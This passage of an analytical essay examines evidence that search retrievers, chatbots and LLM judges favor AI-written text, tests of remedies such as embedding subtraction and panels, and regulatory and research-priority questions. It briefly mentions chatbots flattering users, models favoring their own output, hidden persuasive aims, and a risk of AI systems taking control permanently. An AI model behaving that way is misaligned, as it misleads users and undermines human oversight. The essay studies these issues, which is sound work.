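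Neither method is ideal. A component built to predict words from the original retriever may work badly once training has changed the retriever. A correlation across all passages mostly reflects whether they are on topic, which could hide a larger effect between two passages that mean the same thing. But Xion and Nejdl compared such pairs and found no effect either. Predictable wording probably explains little of source bias in search, and nobody has fully identified the features that explain the rest.

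Predictability may matter more when language models act as judges. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which these judges gave higher scores to predictable text, regardless of who wrote it. If so, we should expect models to share a taste, because models trained on similar text will find similar wording predictable.

### When a chatbot writes the query

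Older search systems, which are still common, mainly match words. In earlier tests they favored human text, but *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this preference depends on who writes the query. Four word-matching systems favored human documents when people wrote the queries, but tended to favor AI documents when GPT-4 rephrased them.

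A person might search for "kettle smells like plastic" and find a forum post that uses those words. A chatbot researching the same question might search for "causes of plastic odor in electric kettles", which better matches an AI-written article about odors and their causes. As chatbots do more of the searching, AI text may therefore gain an advantage even in systems that have no bias of their own.

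### Later tests with AI judges

The five models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment and the main models in the résumé study all date from 2024 or earlier. Later tests suggest that the shared taste persists, although most cover narrow tasks.

- *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that models preferred AI-written summaries to human ones, even when a smaller model had written them. The preference was stronger when the two summaries had fewer words in common.
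- In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rated stories on 11 aspects of creativity without knowing who had written them. The model strongly favored the AI stories, and people did not share its preference. On some aspects, it gave every AI story the same score, even though different models had written them.
- The researchers behind *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* compared feedback by models with feedback by teaching assistants. Models scored their own feedback higher than human experts did, and scored the teaching assistants' feedback lower.

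The creativity result is the most worrying of these for culture. A publisher that used such a judge to sort submissions would favor AI stories and learn little about which of them was best.

Telling a judge who wrote a text can also change its score, but less predictably. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) describes tests in which a label named the supposed author. When the label credited a rival model, Claude scored one text 0.77 points higher, while Gemini scored a different text 0.28 points lower. Judges didn't simply reward their own brand, and a label's effect depended heavily on the text.

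Some evidence also suggests that current chatbots favor similar features in web pages. Żatuchin reports that Wu and colleagues derived rules for what Gemini, GPT and Claude each favor in a page, and found that the three shared 79% to 84% of them. Website owners who want chatbots to cite them can therefore mostly write for all three at once.

### From the laboratory to live systems

The main gap in the evidence is that these experiments measure preferences between matched texts, while live systems choose among pages that differ in many ways. None of the studies above shows that a deployed search engine or chatbot gives people more AI text than it would if style did not affect its choices.

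It is hard to tell from an AI search engine's citations alone whether it prefers AI-written pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four live AI search engines, ran the pages they cited through an AI detector, and found AI-written sources among them. Suppose AI wrote a fifth of the pages that an engine cites. The engine probably favors AI text if AI wrote only a tenth of the relevant pages it could have cited, but probably avoids it if AI wrote half of them.

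Outsiders could test for a preference directly. They could produce several hundred pairs of pages with the same facts, one written by a person and one by AI, and publish them on equally new and obscure websites, assigning the versions to sites at random. Once search engines had found the pages, the researchers would ask chatbots questions that the pages answer and count how often each version was cited. The pages would have to be useful and accurate, since real people might read them.

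Evidence on recommenders and peer review is also indirect. Huang, Bi and colleagues cite experiments that found similar preferences in recommendation, and Xion and Nejdl cite others in which search models preferred AI-generated images and videos. For peer review, the experiment with paper abstracts comes closest, but choosing a paper for a literature review from its abstract is very different from checking its methods. Style might influence an AI reviewer less when it reads the whole paper, or it might influence it more because there is more text.

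The bias could be weaker in practice than in the laboratory. Żatuchin cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which models showed no preference for their own text when they answered factual questions from passages they were given. A model may judge style when asked which of two texts is better, but it has little reason to when asked for the boiling point of ethanol. Live search engines can also consider links, clicks and a site's reputation. AI text is less common on the web's most central sites than on its least central ones, so a search engine that relies heavily on links may favor human text overall even if its retriever favors AI text.

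But small preferences could compound when one AI system chooses from what another has selected. Suppose a retriever favors AI text by 55 to 45, and the chatbot that reads the results independently favors it by 60 to 40. The combined odds are (55 ÷ 45) × (60 ÷ 40), or about 1.8 to 1, so together they would choose an AI-written page over an equally good human-written one about 65% of the time.

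## Can that preference be removed, and is anyone working on it?

In the last example, a retriever and a chatbot that both favored AI text chose the AI-written page about 65% of the time. Correcting only the retriever would lower that to 60%, and correcting only the chatbot would lower it to 55%. A company that wants to give human writers an even chance has to correct both, using different methods, because a retriever compares lists of numbers while a chatbot reads the text.

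### Picking or training a fairer retriever

The easiest remedy for search may be to pick a different retriever. Huang and colleagues measured bias and also search quality, which they scored with NDCG@5, a measure that approaches 1 when the most relevant passages fill the top five places. Over their 14 collections, a general-purpose system called BGE averaged 0.60 for quality, and DRAGON, one of the five retrievers trained on relevance labels, averaged 0.59. DRAGON's average bias was −0.10 (negative scores mean it favored AI text), but BGE's was only −0.01. BGE still favored AI text on financial questions, at −0.15, but a company could switch to it without making its search worse overall.

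The earlier paper *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argued that retrievers that model language better rank passages more accurately but are also more sensitive to predictable wording, and so more biased. BGE's results suggest that companies can avoid this trade-off.

A company that trains its own retriever can change the training examples instead. In the example from the previous section, Huang and colleagues used correct answers to other questions as the incorrect passages, so the retriever could no longer identify the right answer by its fluency.

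Random answers to other questions are easy to reject, so the researchers also ran a version that used whichever of those answers was most similar to the question. For a question about how to descale a kettle, the incorrect passage might be an equally tidy explanation of how to descale a coffee machine.

| Incorrect passages in training | Average bias (ΔNDSR@5) | Search quality (NDCG@5) |
|---|---|---|
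| The usual mix, including general passages | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Random answers to other questions | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| The most similar answers to other questions | −0.023 | 0.478 |

The harder examples gave the same low bias, so the bias seems to depend on whether the correct and incorrect passages differ in style, not on how hard they are to tell apart. Reducing the bias this way also lowers search quality by 3–4%, which a search company might well refuse to accept.

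The averages also make the remedy look better than it is, because small preferences for human text on some collections cancel preferences for AI text on others. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, fell by only about half. On a collection of COVID-19 research, the retriever trained on the most similar answers still scored −0.158.

Changing the source of the questions isn't enough to remove the preference. Huang and colleagues tested a retriever trained only on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, and found an average bias of −0.263. But Xion and Nejdl got a preference for human text when they trained Contriever on human passages from a version of the same data. The two retrievers may have learned from different incorrect passages, which would fit the explanation above, though nobody has tested this directly.

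### Subtracting the difference

Retraining is expensive, so Huang and colleagues also tried correcting the embeddings of finished retrievers. They took pairs of passages with the same meaning, one by a person and one by AI, and subtracted the human embedding from the AI one. The average of these differences points in the direction that separates AI text from human text. Dividing the average by its own length gives a direction *n* of length 1, and the corrected embedding of a passage *v* is

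*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *n*) *n*

The dot means multiplying the numbers in the same position in two lists and adding the results. The retriever scores a passage by taking the dot product of its embedding and the question's.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If *n* is (0.6, 0.8), the human passage is (2, 1), the AI version is (2.3, 1.4) and the question is (1, 1), then the human passage scores 2 + 1 = 3.0 and the AI version scores 2.3 + 1.4 = 3.7. For the human passage, *v* · *n* is 2.0, so the correction subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the AI version, *v* · *n* is 2.5, so the correction subtracts (1.5, 2.0) and also leaves (0.8, −0.6). Both passages now score 0.2.

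In practice the correction is only partial. Huang and colleagues estimated the direction from collections other than the one they were testing, using 100 pairs from each. Between 13% and 68% of the average bias remained, depending on the retriever. One reason is that AI changes passages in different ways. In a collection of Wikipedia passages, the average cosine similarity between a passage's change and the shared direction was only 0.15. For a passage called "Infinity Watch" it was −0.22, so AI had moved that passage partly in the opposite direction.

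The method barely reduces search quality. In an earlier version of the experiment, which estimated the direction separately for each collection, average NDCG@5 fell by no more than 0.003 for any of the five retrievers. Most of the AI passages came from Llama 2, a model from 2023, but the method also worked on text by the newer Qwen3-32B, where it left 24–52% of the bias. Huang and colleagues appear to have estimated the direction again from Qwen's text, so a search company might have to do the same for each popular new model. Each estimate requires at most about a thousand rewritten passages.

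### Correcting for predictable wording

Wang and colleagues' method adjusts the final score instead of the embedding:

corrected score = original score − *β* × perplexity

Here *β* is the estimated effect of perplexity on the score. If predictable text scores higher, *β* is negative, and the correction raises the scores of the least predictable passages most. For example, if *β* is −0.02, an AI passage with a score of 0.80 and a perplexity of 10 rises to 1.00, and so does a human passage with a score of 0.60 and a perplexity of 20.

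The method needs only 128 pairs of passages to estimate *β*, and it usually lowered search quality by less than two points out of 100, except with a basic retriever that lost almost eight points on medical questions. The correction also carried over to new writers. When Wang and colleagues estimated *β* from Llama 2's text and applied it to passages by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, the bias shrank in 13 of the 18 combinations of retriever and writer and grew in the other five.

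Its main fault is that it often overcorrects. In the main experiment, ten of 18 results favored human text afterward, and in five the bias was larger than before. One retriever's Relative Δ on scientific papers went from −30.9, a strong preference for AI text, to +32.1, a similarly strong preference for human text. When Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on the same retrievers, subtracting the direction left 51% of the bias and correcting for perplexity left 65%.

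The reason may be that predictable wording explains little of the bias, as Xion and Nejdl found. Human text is usually less predictable than AI text, so a bonus for unpredictable text will favor human writers whatever causes the bias. If predictable wording explains little of it, the correction acts as a crude AI detector and doesn't remove the cause.

### Instructions and panels

Chatbots and other models that judge text need different remedies. For the hiring experiment, Xu and colleagues first told the model not to consider or infer whether a person or AI had written a résumé, and to "Focus only on the quality of the content." They then had the original model vote in a panel with two small Llama models. The table shows by how many percentage points each model still preferred its own summaries to human ones.

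| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction cut the bias by between 17% and 62%. It costs almost nothing, so any employer that screens résumés with a language model might as well add it. But GPT-4o, with a remaining bias of 61 points, would still choose its own summary about four times out of five.

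The panel cut the bias by 60–71%, but random votes from its two small models could account for much of that. Suppose GPT-4o picks the AI summary 91% of the time and the small models each pick at random. Half the time the small models agree and decide the vote, so the panel's choice is random. The other half, they disagree and GPT-4o decides. Overall, the panel picks the AI summary in 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 91% = 70.5% of cases, which halves the bias from 82 points to 41. Random votes would also make the employer worse at telling good candidates from bad ones. The real panel cut the bias by more than half, but Xu and colleagues don't report whether it still picked the stronger candidates.

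A panel of large models would probably judge résumés better, but it could strengthen the bias toward AI text. If three models each independently pick the AI text 80% of the time, the majority picks it about 90% of the time. Panels are better at reducing a model's preference for its own output, as long as the models come from different families. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that judges favored models from their own family even though no judge scored its own output.

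### Hiding the style

If models respond to style, a curator could remove differences in style before the model chooses. This has partly worked against own-model preference. Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting two answers into the same style reduced that preference by a third to a half. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms lowered it, but it came back when they made the two texts' styles more fully alike. They suggest that models can recognize their own work at many levels of meaning, not only by its wording.

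Some decisions can be made without considering style. A shopping assistant could turn every kettle description into a list of price, capacity and noise level, and compare the lists. An employer could delete the summary from each résumé and compare work histories. This wouldn't help a publisher choosing between short stories, because the writing is most of what readers are paying for. Removing style would therefore do more for fair shopping and hiring than for the variety of literature.

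Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict. This reduced own-model preference by 31.5% on average and required only a new prompt. The researchers measured the preference on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as about equally good. That method is reasonable when AI wrote both answers, but it would be a poor test for AI–AI bias, because the scoring models might also overrate AI text, so people might not rate the paired answers as equal.

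*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) applies an idea similar to Huang and colleagues' subtraction, but inside the judge. It finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the judge's preference for its own model's output, then steers the model away from it. Outsiders can't do this to a commercial chatbot because they have no access to its internal activity.

Research on a related preference suggests that information can help too. For *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), Song, Park and colleagues had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and scientific papers. The models favored some websites over others, even between items that met the same requirements. The researchers also tested pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a disfavored site, models that chose just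 one of the two picked the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, they picked the worse item only 2% of the time. The researchers weakened the preference by supplying missing details about the items, or by telling the model not to rely on preconceptions about a site.

This isn't AI–AI bias, since the experiment didn't ask who had written the pages, but researchers could use the same design to study it.

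### Could a correction do harm?

Some AI text is better than the human text it competes with, and a corrected model could choose it too rarely. People in Laurito and colleagues' experiment preferred GPT-4's abstracts to scientists' own 61% of the time. If a company adjusted a model to choose AI and human abstracts equally often, the model would choose the AI ones 11 percentage points less often than people did. The right target is 61% for abstracts but would be 36% for product descriptions, so companies need human judgments of each kind of text to know how much to correct.

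A bonus for unpredictable text also hurts people who write plainly. If a nurse explains how to clean a wound in short, ordinary sentences, the text may be very easy for a model to predict. Wang and colleagues' correction could then rank that page below a more eccentric one. It would similarly disadvantage someone who writes in a second language and uses AI to fix the grammar.

Such a bonus would also reward AI text disguised as human writing. In the example above, suppose a company overestimates the effect of perplexity and uses −0.03 instead of −0.02, so the human passage gets 1.20 and the AI passage 1.10. A spammer could then outrank the human passage again by telling a model to write less predictably, even though the new text would be no more useful and harder to read.

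Subtracting a direction avoids most of this problem. It removes the same component from every passage, so a writer gains nothing by having more or less of that style. Unlike Deezer's rule for songs, it doesn't require anyone to decide which pages are AI-made, so it can't mislabel a human's writing as AI-made. The spammer could still exploit the bias that remains, but would first have to find out what causes it.

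Another objection is that the search system may have no bias to remove. Huang and colleagues argue in their earlier study of word-matching systems that these systems only favor documents whose mix of words resembles the query's. They suggest, among other things, rewarding that match explicitly. This seems risky if chatbots write the queries, because it would increase the advantage of AI-written pages. A chatbot could instead run a second search using the words its user typed.

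### How many people work on this?

People who worry about AI curators often say that almost nobody works on the problem, which is hard to check because researchers call it by several names, including AI–AI bias, source bias, self-preference and LLM-as-a-judge bias. The count for this comparison is twelve papers, four already known and eight found in ten searches of arXiv, where computer scientists post most of their papers. It includes work on models' preference for their own output but leaves out related subjects, such as the preferences for websites that Song and colleagues studied.

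| Subject | Papers | Papers that test a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Search systems that favor AI text | 4 | 2 |
| Language models that favor AI text over human text | 3 | 1 |
| Judges that favor their own or related models | 5 | 3 |

The reference lists of these 12 papers add about two dozen more, and the later tests described in the previous section bring the total to roughly 40. Eleven of the 12 papers have 46 different authors in ten teams, so perhaps 150 people have worked on the subject, most of them on one or two papers. About as many people work on persuasion and flattery.

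The claim is therefore wrong about research in general, but nearly right about remedies that would help human writers. Only three of the 12 papers test such a remedy, each from a different team. Much of the other work is for AI developers who use models to grade models and don't want the grader to favor related models. That favoritism may be less common than reported. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Żatuchin, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) found that only about half of the reported cases of own-model preference held up under a stricter test.

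Much of the work on search comes from China. Huang and most of the co-authors on the two Huang papers work at the State Key Laboratory of AI Safety in Beijing, and one co-author works at Baidu, China's best-known search company. The National Natural Science Foundation of China supports Yang's team in Chengdu. Żatuchin's reanalysis had no funding. This looks like ordinary university and state research, almost none of which would show up in a count of AI safety charities and their grants.

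### After the paper comes out

The searches covered research papers, not company documents, court cases or campaigns, so they could have missed work on adoption, audits, regulation or advocacy. But the papers show little sign of such work. Huang, Wang, Xu and their colleagues don't report that any company uses their methods. Baidu would be an obvious place to try the subtraction, since it employs one of the people who developed it.

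At least one developer has tested for part of the problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published with the model in 2025, includes a test of own-model preference, which is whether the model favors itself when it has to choose. A model could easily pass this test and still choose AI-written kettle descriptions over human-written ones nine times out of ten. Adding a comparison with human text would be simple because Laurito and colleagues have published their data.

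Any company that adopts a remedy will also have to keep checking that it works. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a research review, reports that most studies train and test a system only once. In simulations with many rounds of retraining, some remedies that worked at first later failed. In search, likewise, a retriever trained on balanced examples this year may relearn the old preference next year if its new training passages contain more AI text.

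Companies have less reason to resist these changes than social media platforms have to resist new rankings. An employer gains nothing from interviewing the candidates with the most machine-like summaries, and a search engine gains nothing from placing a fluent page above a more useful one. Companies may not know that their systems have this preference, since employers, for example, don't find out which of the candidates they rejected were good.

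### Would competition law cover it?

The EU's Digital Markets Act already forbids one kind of biased ranking, in which the largest platforms rank their own products and services above similar ones from other companies. In the best-known case, which predates the act, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for ranking its own price-comparison service above its rivals' in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

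Such a rule depends on ownership. Investigators could identify Google's comparison service and check where it appeared. But if Google's chatbot prefers kettle descriptions written by a language model, no Google product benefits. The kettles belong to other companies, and the sellers may have used a competitor's model to describe them. So even a chatbot's strong preference for its own model's writing might fall outside the rule.

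Even if a regulator eliminated each model's preference for its own output, the models' kettle recommendations would hardly change, because models from different companies share the preference that matters most.

The act also requires fair and non-discriminatory conditions for ranking. A group of small traders might try to use that requirement, but they would have to show that a preference for a writing style disadvantages businesses like theirs. The platform could reply that anyone can use a chatbot to write a description. That reply might well win in court, but it would confirm the worry about cultural drift, because the platform would in effect be telling people to write like AI if they want customers.

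### New York's hiring audits

Anti-discrimination rules are a closer match, because they concern who is disadvantaged and apply regardless of ownership. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool. The audits compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

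Existing fairness audits don't compare candidates who used AI with candidates who didn't. Xu and colleagues write that these audits don't directly address this bias, and they suggest adding it. They also suggest requiring employers to disclose whether they use AI to screen résumés and what safeguards they have.

An auditor could do this cheaply by taking a few hundred résumés written before chatbots existed, having several models rewrite the summaries, and running both versions through the tool. The auditor would need several models because an employer's tool might treat one model's style differently from another's. People would also need to compare the summaries, for the same reason they did in the study by Laurito and colleagues.

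Getting employers to comply is harder. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers in the months after New York began enforcing its law, and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially helps to make the decision or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such a tool, thinks the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

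The city did little to find out. In December 2025, New York State auditors reported that the city agency in charge had looked at 32 companies and found one that seemed not to comply. The auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The agency had mostly waited for complaints, but a rejected candidate rarely knows that software was involved, let alone that it preferred someone else's prose. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, which is probably less than an audit costs.

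A requirement to test for AI–AI bias would fail in the same way if it relied on employers to disclose that they use screening software. Most employers buy this software from a vendor, so a city could put the duty on vendors instead and test their products itself. It would need access to a limited number of products and one good set of résumés, and it could publish the results for each named product even if no employer admitted to using it.

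## Where would another researcher or campaigner count most?

A researcher or campaigner could spend the year testing hiring software for a preference for AI prose, or working on feeds, flattery or the sameness of chatbots' answers. The table compares these four drivers.

| Driver | Current effort | Best measured lever | Closest precedent | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model bias | A few hundred people, few full time | Trained hints gave 2.5 times as many distinct answers | Some DeepSeek models became more distinctive, perhaps by accident | Users see one answer at a time, so variety doesn't sell |
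| Commercial ranking for engagement | A few hundred researchers outside the companies | New rankings reduced dislike of the other party by about 1.5 degrees out of 100 | X's reported cut in posts that provoke anger | Only platforms can change their feeds, and they may lose money |
| Goal-directed influence | Over 1,000 people in AI safety, perhaps 100–200 of them or others on persuasion and flattery | Training text about well-behaved AI cut misaligned answers from 45% to 9% | Tests for manipulation before release | Campaigns can use downloadable models, and users like flattery |
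| AI curators that prefer AI-made content | About 150 people, most on one or two papers | A different search model had almost no average bias and searched equally well | New York's hiring audits, which don't cover this bias | Nobody knows how much it matters in live systems |

We can't use the sizes of these effects to pick the best lever, because warmth toward the other party and the number of distinct jokes have no common scale. Nobody has shown, also, that any of the four levers changes culture itself, meaning what people make and pass on.

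### How much would one more person add?

A headcount overstates the effort on AI curators. If most of those 150 people spent a few months on the subject, their combined work equals that of perhaps 10 to 30 full-time researchers. The next table gives similar rough estimates for other fields. For one more person to be as useful in another field as on AI curators, doubling the effort there would have to do a certain multiple of the good that doubling it on AI curators would do. The last column shows that multiple for each field.

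| Field | Full-time researchers | Added by one more | Advantage needed to match AI curators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI curators | 10–30 | 3–10% | none |
| Shared model bias | 30–100 | 1–3% | 1–10 times |
| Persuasion and flattery | 50–150 | 0.7–2% | 2–15 times |
| Feeds | 100–300 | 0.3–1% | 3–30 times |
| All technical AI safety | 600–1,200 | 0.1–0.2% | 20–120 times |

Suppose 20 people work on AI curators and 200 on feeds, which are mid-range values. Suppose also that feeds do three times as much harm, and that doubling the research would solve the same share of either problem. One more person on AI curators would then do about 3.3 times (10 ÷ 3) as much good as one more person on feeds.

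Two uncertainties could reverse that lead. First, live search engines and chatbots may not show the preference that researchers found in the laboratory. If there is only a one in five chance that they do, the expected benefit of work on AI curators falls to a fifth, and feeds lead by 1.5 to 1. Second, search companies may employ people who already remove such biases and publish nothing about it. If there are 180 of them, 200 people work on AI curators in total, and that alone would put feeds ahead by 3 to 1. The figure for feeds also leaves out company staff, so counting them on both sides might change the comparison less. Conversely, if platforms' reluctance halves what feed research can achieve, AI curators' original lead doubles to nearly 7 to 1.

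Technical AI safety overtakes every other option if goal-directed influence could end in AI systems taking control permanently, since the harm could then easily be more than 120 times as great. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, takes that danger seriously. In interview highlights published by Rob Wiblin, he calls ordinary research on losing control of AI massively underfunded in absolute terms. He thinks work on keeping a whole civilization aligned with people is even more underfunded relative to its importance, but also much harder to make progress on. Some of that work also isn't neglected in the usual sense, because almost everyone already favors better institutions.

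*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment, the extreme versions of slow cultural harm, share the assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. Anyone who doubts that assumption should put less weight on the worst outcomes, which would make feeds and flattery higher priorities.

80,000 Hours treats a difference of up to about 30 times on its scale as close. By that standard, these guesses for AI curators, shared model bias, persuasion and feeds are too close to rank, so someone who has spent ten years studying social media should probably keep studying it.

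### Where campaigns are ready

A campaigner needs something worth demanding and someone who can grant it, which produces a different order from the one for researchers.

Feeds are the most ready for a campaign. Researchers have tried alternative rankings on thousands of people, it is clear which companies to ask, and European law already gives vetted researchers a right to request internal data. Campaigners could reasonably demand that a platform give a few percent of its users a feed ranked to show less hostility for a year and publish the results. If the platform chose whole towns or groups of friends rather than scattered individuals, the test could also show whether people began to post differently. This is a smaller request than a permanent change, and it would produce evidence that outsiders can't get by themselves.

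Flattery is nearly as ready for a campaign. Developers can measure it, a less flattering model leaves people more willing to make up after a quarrel, and companies have a commercial reason to do too little about it. Campaigners could press each company to publish how often a new model endorses harmful behavior. They can't yet ask companies to test for hidden aims in political conversations because no reliable test exists, so that part of goal-directed influence needs researchers.

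A general campaign about AI curators would be premature. If campaigners persuaded lawmakers to act and a good audit then found no preference for AI text in live systems, the lawmakers would have a reason to ignore the next warning. But campaigners could already ask for changes that take little work, such as adding human text to developers' tests of whether a model prefers its own output.

Shared model bias needs one good experiment before a campaign. If writers who use a more varied assistant still write similar stories, there is no point in spending two years persuading companies to change their defaults.

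### The case for measuring first

Perhaps the next person should study what is happening to culture before anyone tries to fix it. 80,000 Hours guesses that research to understand gradual disempowerment is the best way to help for now, because people know so little about it. It expects policy work to become important once the threats and possible solutions are clearer.

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed content humans make, how common and how deep relationships with AI become, and how ideas pass from person to person as AI spreads. They would also test whether leading models can move people emotionally or invent new ideologies, since most tests of AI cover science and mathematics. They leave open how to distinguish help that makes people more capable from help that displaces them. Measuring hours of chatbot use might not be enough, since a novelist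 who uses AI to check historical details could report the same number as one who lets it choose the plot.

The best argument for starting now is that some records can't be collected later. If nobody saved a representative sample of posts from X before it changed its ranking, one can't be reconstructed from people's memories. The same applies to how people write letters, choose music or settle arguments before they start consulting AI. Measuring a cultural change that takes 20 years requires a baseline, and each year of delay makes that baseline less useful as a picture of life before AI.

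Researchers have shown they can measure such things for individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined many real conversations with AI assistants. In some, the assistant wrote a complete script for a personal decision that depended on the user's values, and the user seemed to follow it word for word. The potential for such disempowerment also became more common over time in user feedback data, though the researchers don't know why.

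Measuring a society is harder. Deger Turan, who co-wrote the original paper and runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is one of several people trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would measure whether people can still advance their interests. Duvenaud said in the interview that this requires first defining what it means for a group to want something, and then estimating what would have happened otherwise.

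Duvenaud is also working on a way to check forecasts. He and several others are training a language model only on text written before about 1930. They can measure the probability it assigns to real headlines from 1940, improve the method until it predicts the past well, and then use the same method with a current model to forecast 2035.

This is ingenious, but *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* gives a reason to expect worse results for the future than for the past. It compares the problem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both where a particle is and how it is moving. Better AI tools can describe a culture more exactly, but the same technology is used to build agents that then change the culture, which makes forecasts less reliable. Today's models will help write the newspapers of 2035, whereas the model trained on text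 from before 1930 played no part in writing those of 1940.

Some of the next few people to join the field should work on measurement, mainly to preserve records. But easy repairs shouldn't wait for better measurement. For example, a company doesn't need a national index of culture before it replaces a search model with a less biased one that works equally well.

### An index of human influence

In *Memetic Capture*, Subramanyam Sahoo proposes a more ambitious plan, in which measurements would trigger binding rules. He argues that people can see when they have lost a job or a vote, but have no reason to complain about a culture that has changed what they want. Boycotts, elections and public comments may therefore come too late, so the rules should exist before the products do.

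Sahoo's Cultural Human Influence Index adds up four scores between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight, with the weights adding to 1:

index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity

The diversity score uses Shannon entropy, which is higher when output is spread more evenly across more categories. Four equally common styles have an entropy of 2 bits, while styles with shares of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% have 1.75 bits. The table gives all four scores for an invented country.

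| Score | How to calculate it | Invented values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 − AI's share of attention, averaged across fields such as music and news | AI gets 10% of listening and 40% of reading, and the two count equally | 0.75 |
| Selection | Share of curation decisions under meaningful human oversight, weighted by reach | 10% on feeds, with 80% of the reach, and 90% at broadcasters, with 20% | 0.26 |
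| Participation | Social time with people ÷ social time with people or AI | 4 hours a day with people and 1 with AI | 0.80 |
| Diversity | Entropy of AI output ÷ entropy of human output, up to a maximum of 1 | 1.75 bits ÷ 2 bits | 0.875 |

The country's score changes with the weights even when its culture stays the same. It scores 0.67 with equal weights, 0.42 if selection gets 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, and 0.75 if selection gets 10% and the others 30% each.

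Sahoo leaves the weights to citizens in each country or region because he doesn't want experts to settle them. That is more democratic, but scores of 0.67 in one place and 0.60 in another may not show which has more human influence, which makes the worldwide dashboard he proposes hard to interpret. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) instead uses fixed weights to score human influence on a social network of AI agents. A language model rated 226,938 posts on nine features, and a formula combined the ratings. For example, a post got 0.20 points toward its score for a strongly forced show of being an AI and 0.10 for a weaker one. Fixed weights let researchers compare posts, but someone still has to justify 0.20 rather than 0.15. Publishing the four cultural scores separately would avoid most of the argument over weights.

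A worse fault is that the diversity score can rise when a country's culture narrows. If people begin to imitate AI and the entropy of human output falls from 2 bits to 1.75, the country's score rises from 0.875 to a perfect 1. Sahoo notices that the human baseline could shrink and says citizens should then adjust the minimum score they require. Comparing AI output with a fixed sample of human work from before 2022 would be simpler, although it would count some healthy changes in taste as losses.

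The thresholds also need work. If any score fell by more than a chosen number of points within 12 months, an official review would start, and companies would have to defend their products. With a limit of five points, a production score that loses four points a year would drop from 75 to 35 in a decade without causing a review. A second limit on the total fall over, say, five years would catch this kind of gradual loss, which the plan is meant to counter. False alarms are also likely. Two estimates of AI's share of web pages in the summer of 2026 differed by 14 points, probably because of their methods, so a change of method could be mistaken for a sudden cultural shift.

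Above all, the index counts human involvement whether or not it benefits anyone. A feed that human editors fill with insults would score better on selection than an automated feed that people are glad they used. So a country could raise all four scores while its culture drifted further from what people want.

### Should citizens' assemblies have binding power?

Sahoo would have the weights chosen by permanent citizens' assemblies, whose rotating members would be selected by lot, with guaranteed places for groups such as indigenous peoples and linguistic minorities. Regulators would have to follow an assembly's decisions, but courts could review them on fundamental rights. New kinds of AI cultural product would need approval before release. An international body, with votes weighted by cultural diversity instead of wealth, would help countries recognize one another's standards and could recommend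 that they all suspend a risky product.

Social media is the best argument for acting this early. Once billions of people use a product and thousands of businesses depend on it, a regulator who finds a serious fault faces a rich company and many annoyed customers. A regulator who acts before the launch has much less to undo. Citizens chosen by lot also don't have to win elections, so they have less reason than politicians to favor media that flatter the government.

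But requiring approval delays good products along with bad ones. Sahoo proves that a new kind of product causes no cultural disempowerment during its review, because nobody can use it then. The same proof would have worked for the printing press, so it doesn't show whether the delay is worth it.

Approval also gives an assembly a lot of power over private life. In Sahoo's example of an AI companion, the assembly would decide whether the product fits the relationships a community prefers. A teenager whose family and neighbors disapprove of them may most need someone to talk to outside those relationships. Sahoo would let communities opt out of rules they disagree with, but a lonely person usually needs to opt out as an individual.

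Sahoo also acknowledges that organized groups could capture an assembly, that an official statement of a community's values could freeze a debate its members are still having, and that poorer countries may lack the staff to run the system. Citizens might also choose more AI culture than the index favors. If they choose this freely and stay happy with it, it may not be drift.

One more person could be useful here without founding an international body, by helping a city give the same evidence about a library's book-recommending chatbot to two separate assemblies chosen by lot and compare their advice. The library could start by trying the few rules both assemblies agreed on, but if they disagreed about nearly everything, it would be hard to justify making either decision binding.

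### Changing what pays

Campaigners against the advertising business might object that all these proposals start in the wrong place. Feeds rank by engagement because engagement sells advertisements, and chatbots flatter because flattered users come back. A company won't use even a perfect technical remedy if it would earn less by doing so, so on this view reformers should change what is profitable and let engineers respond.

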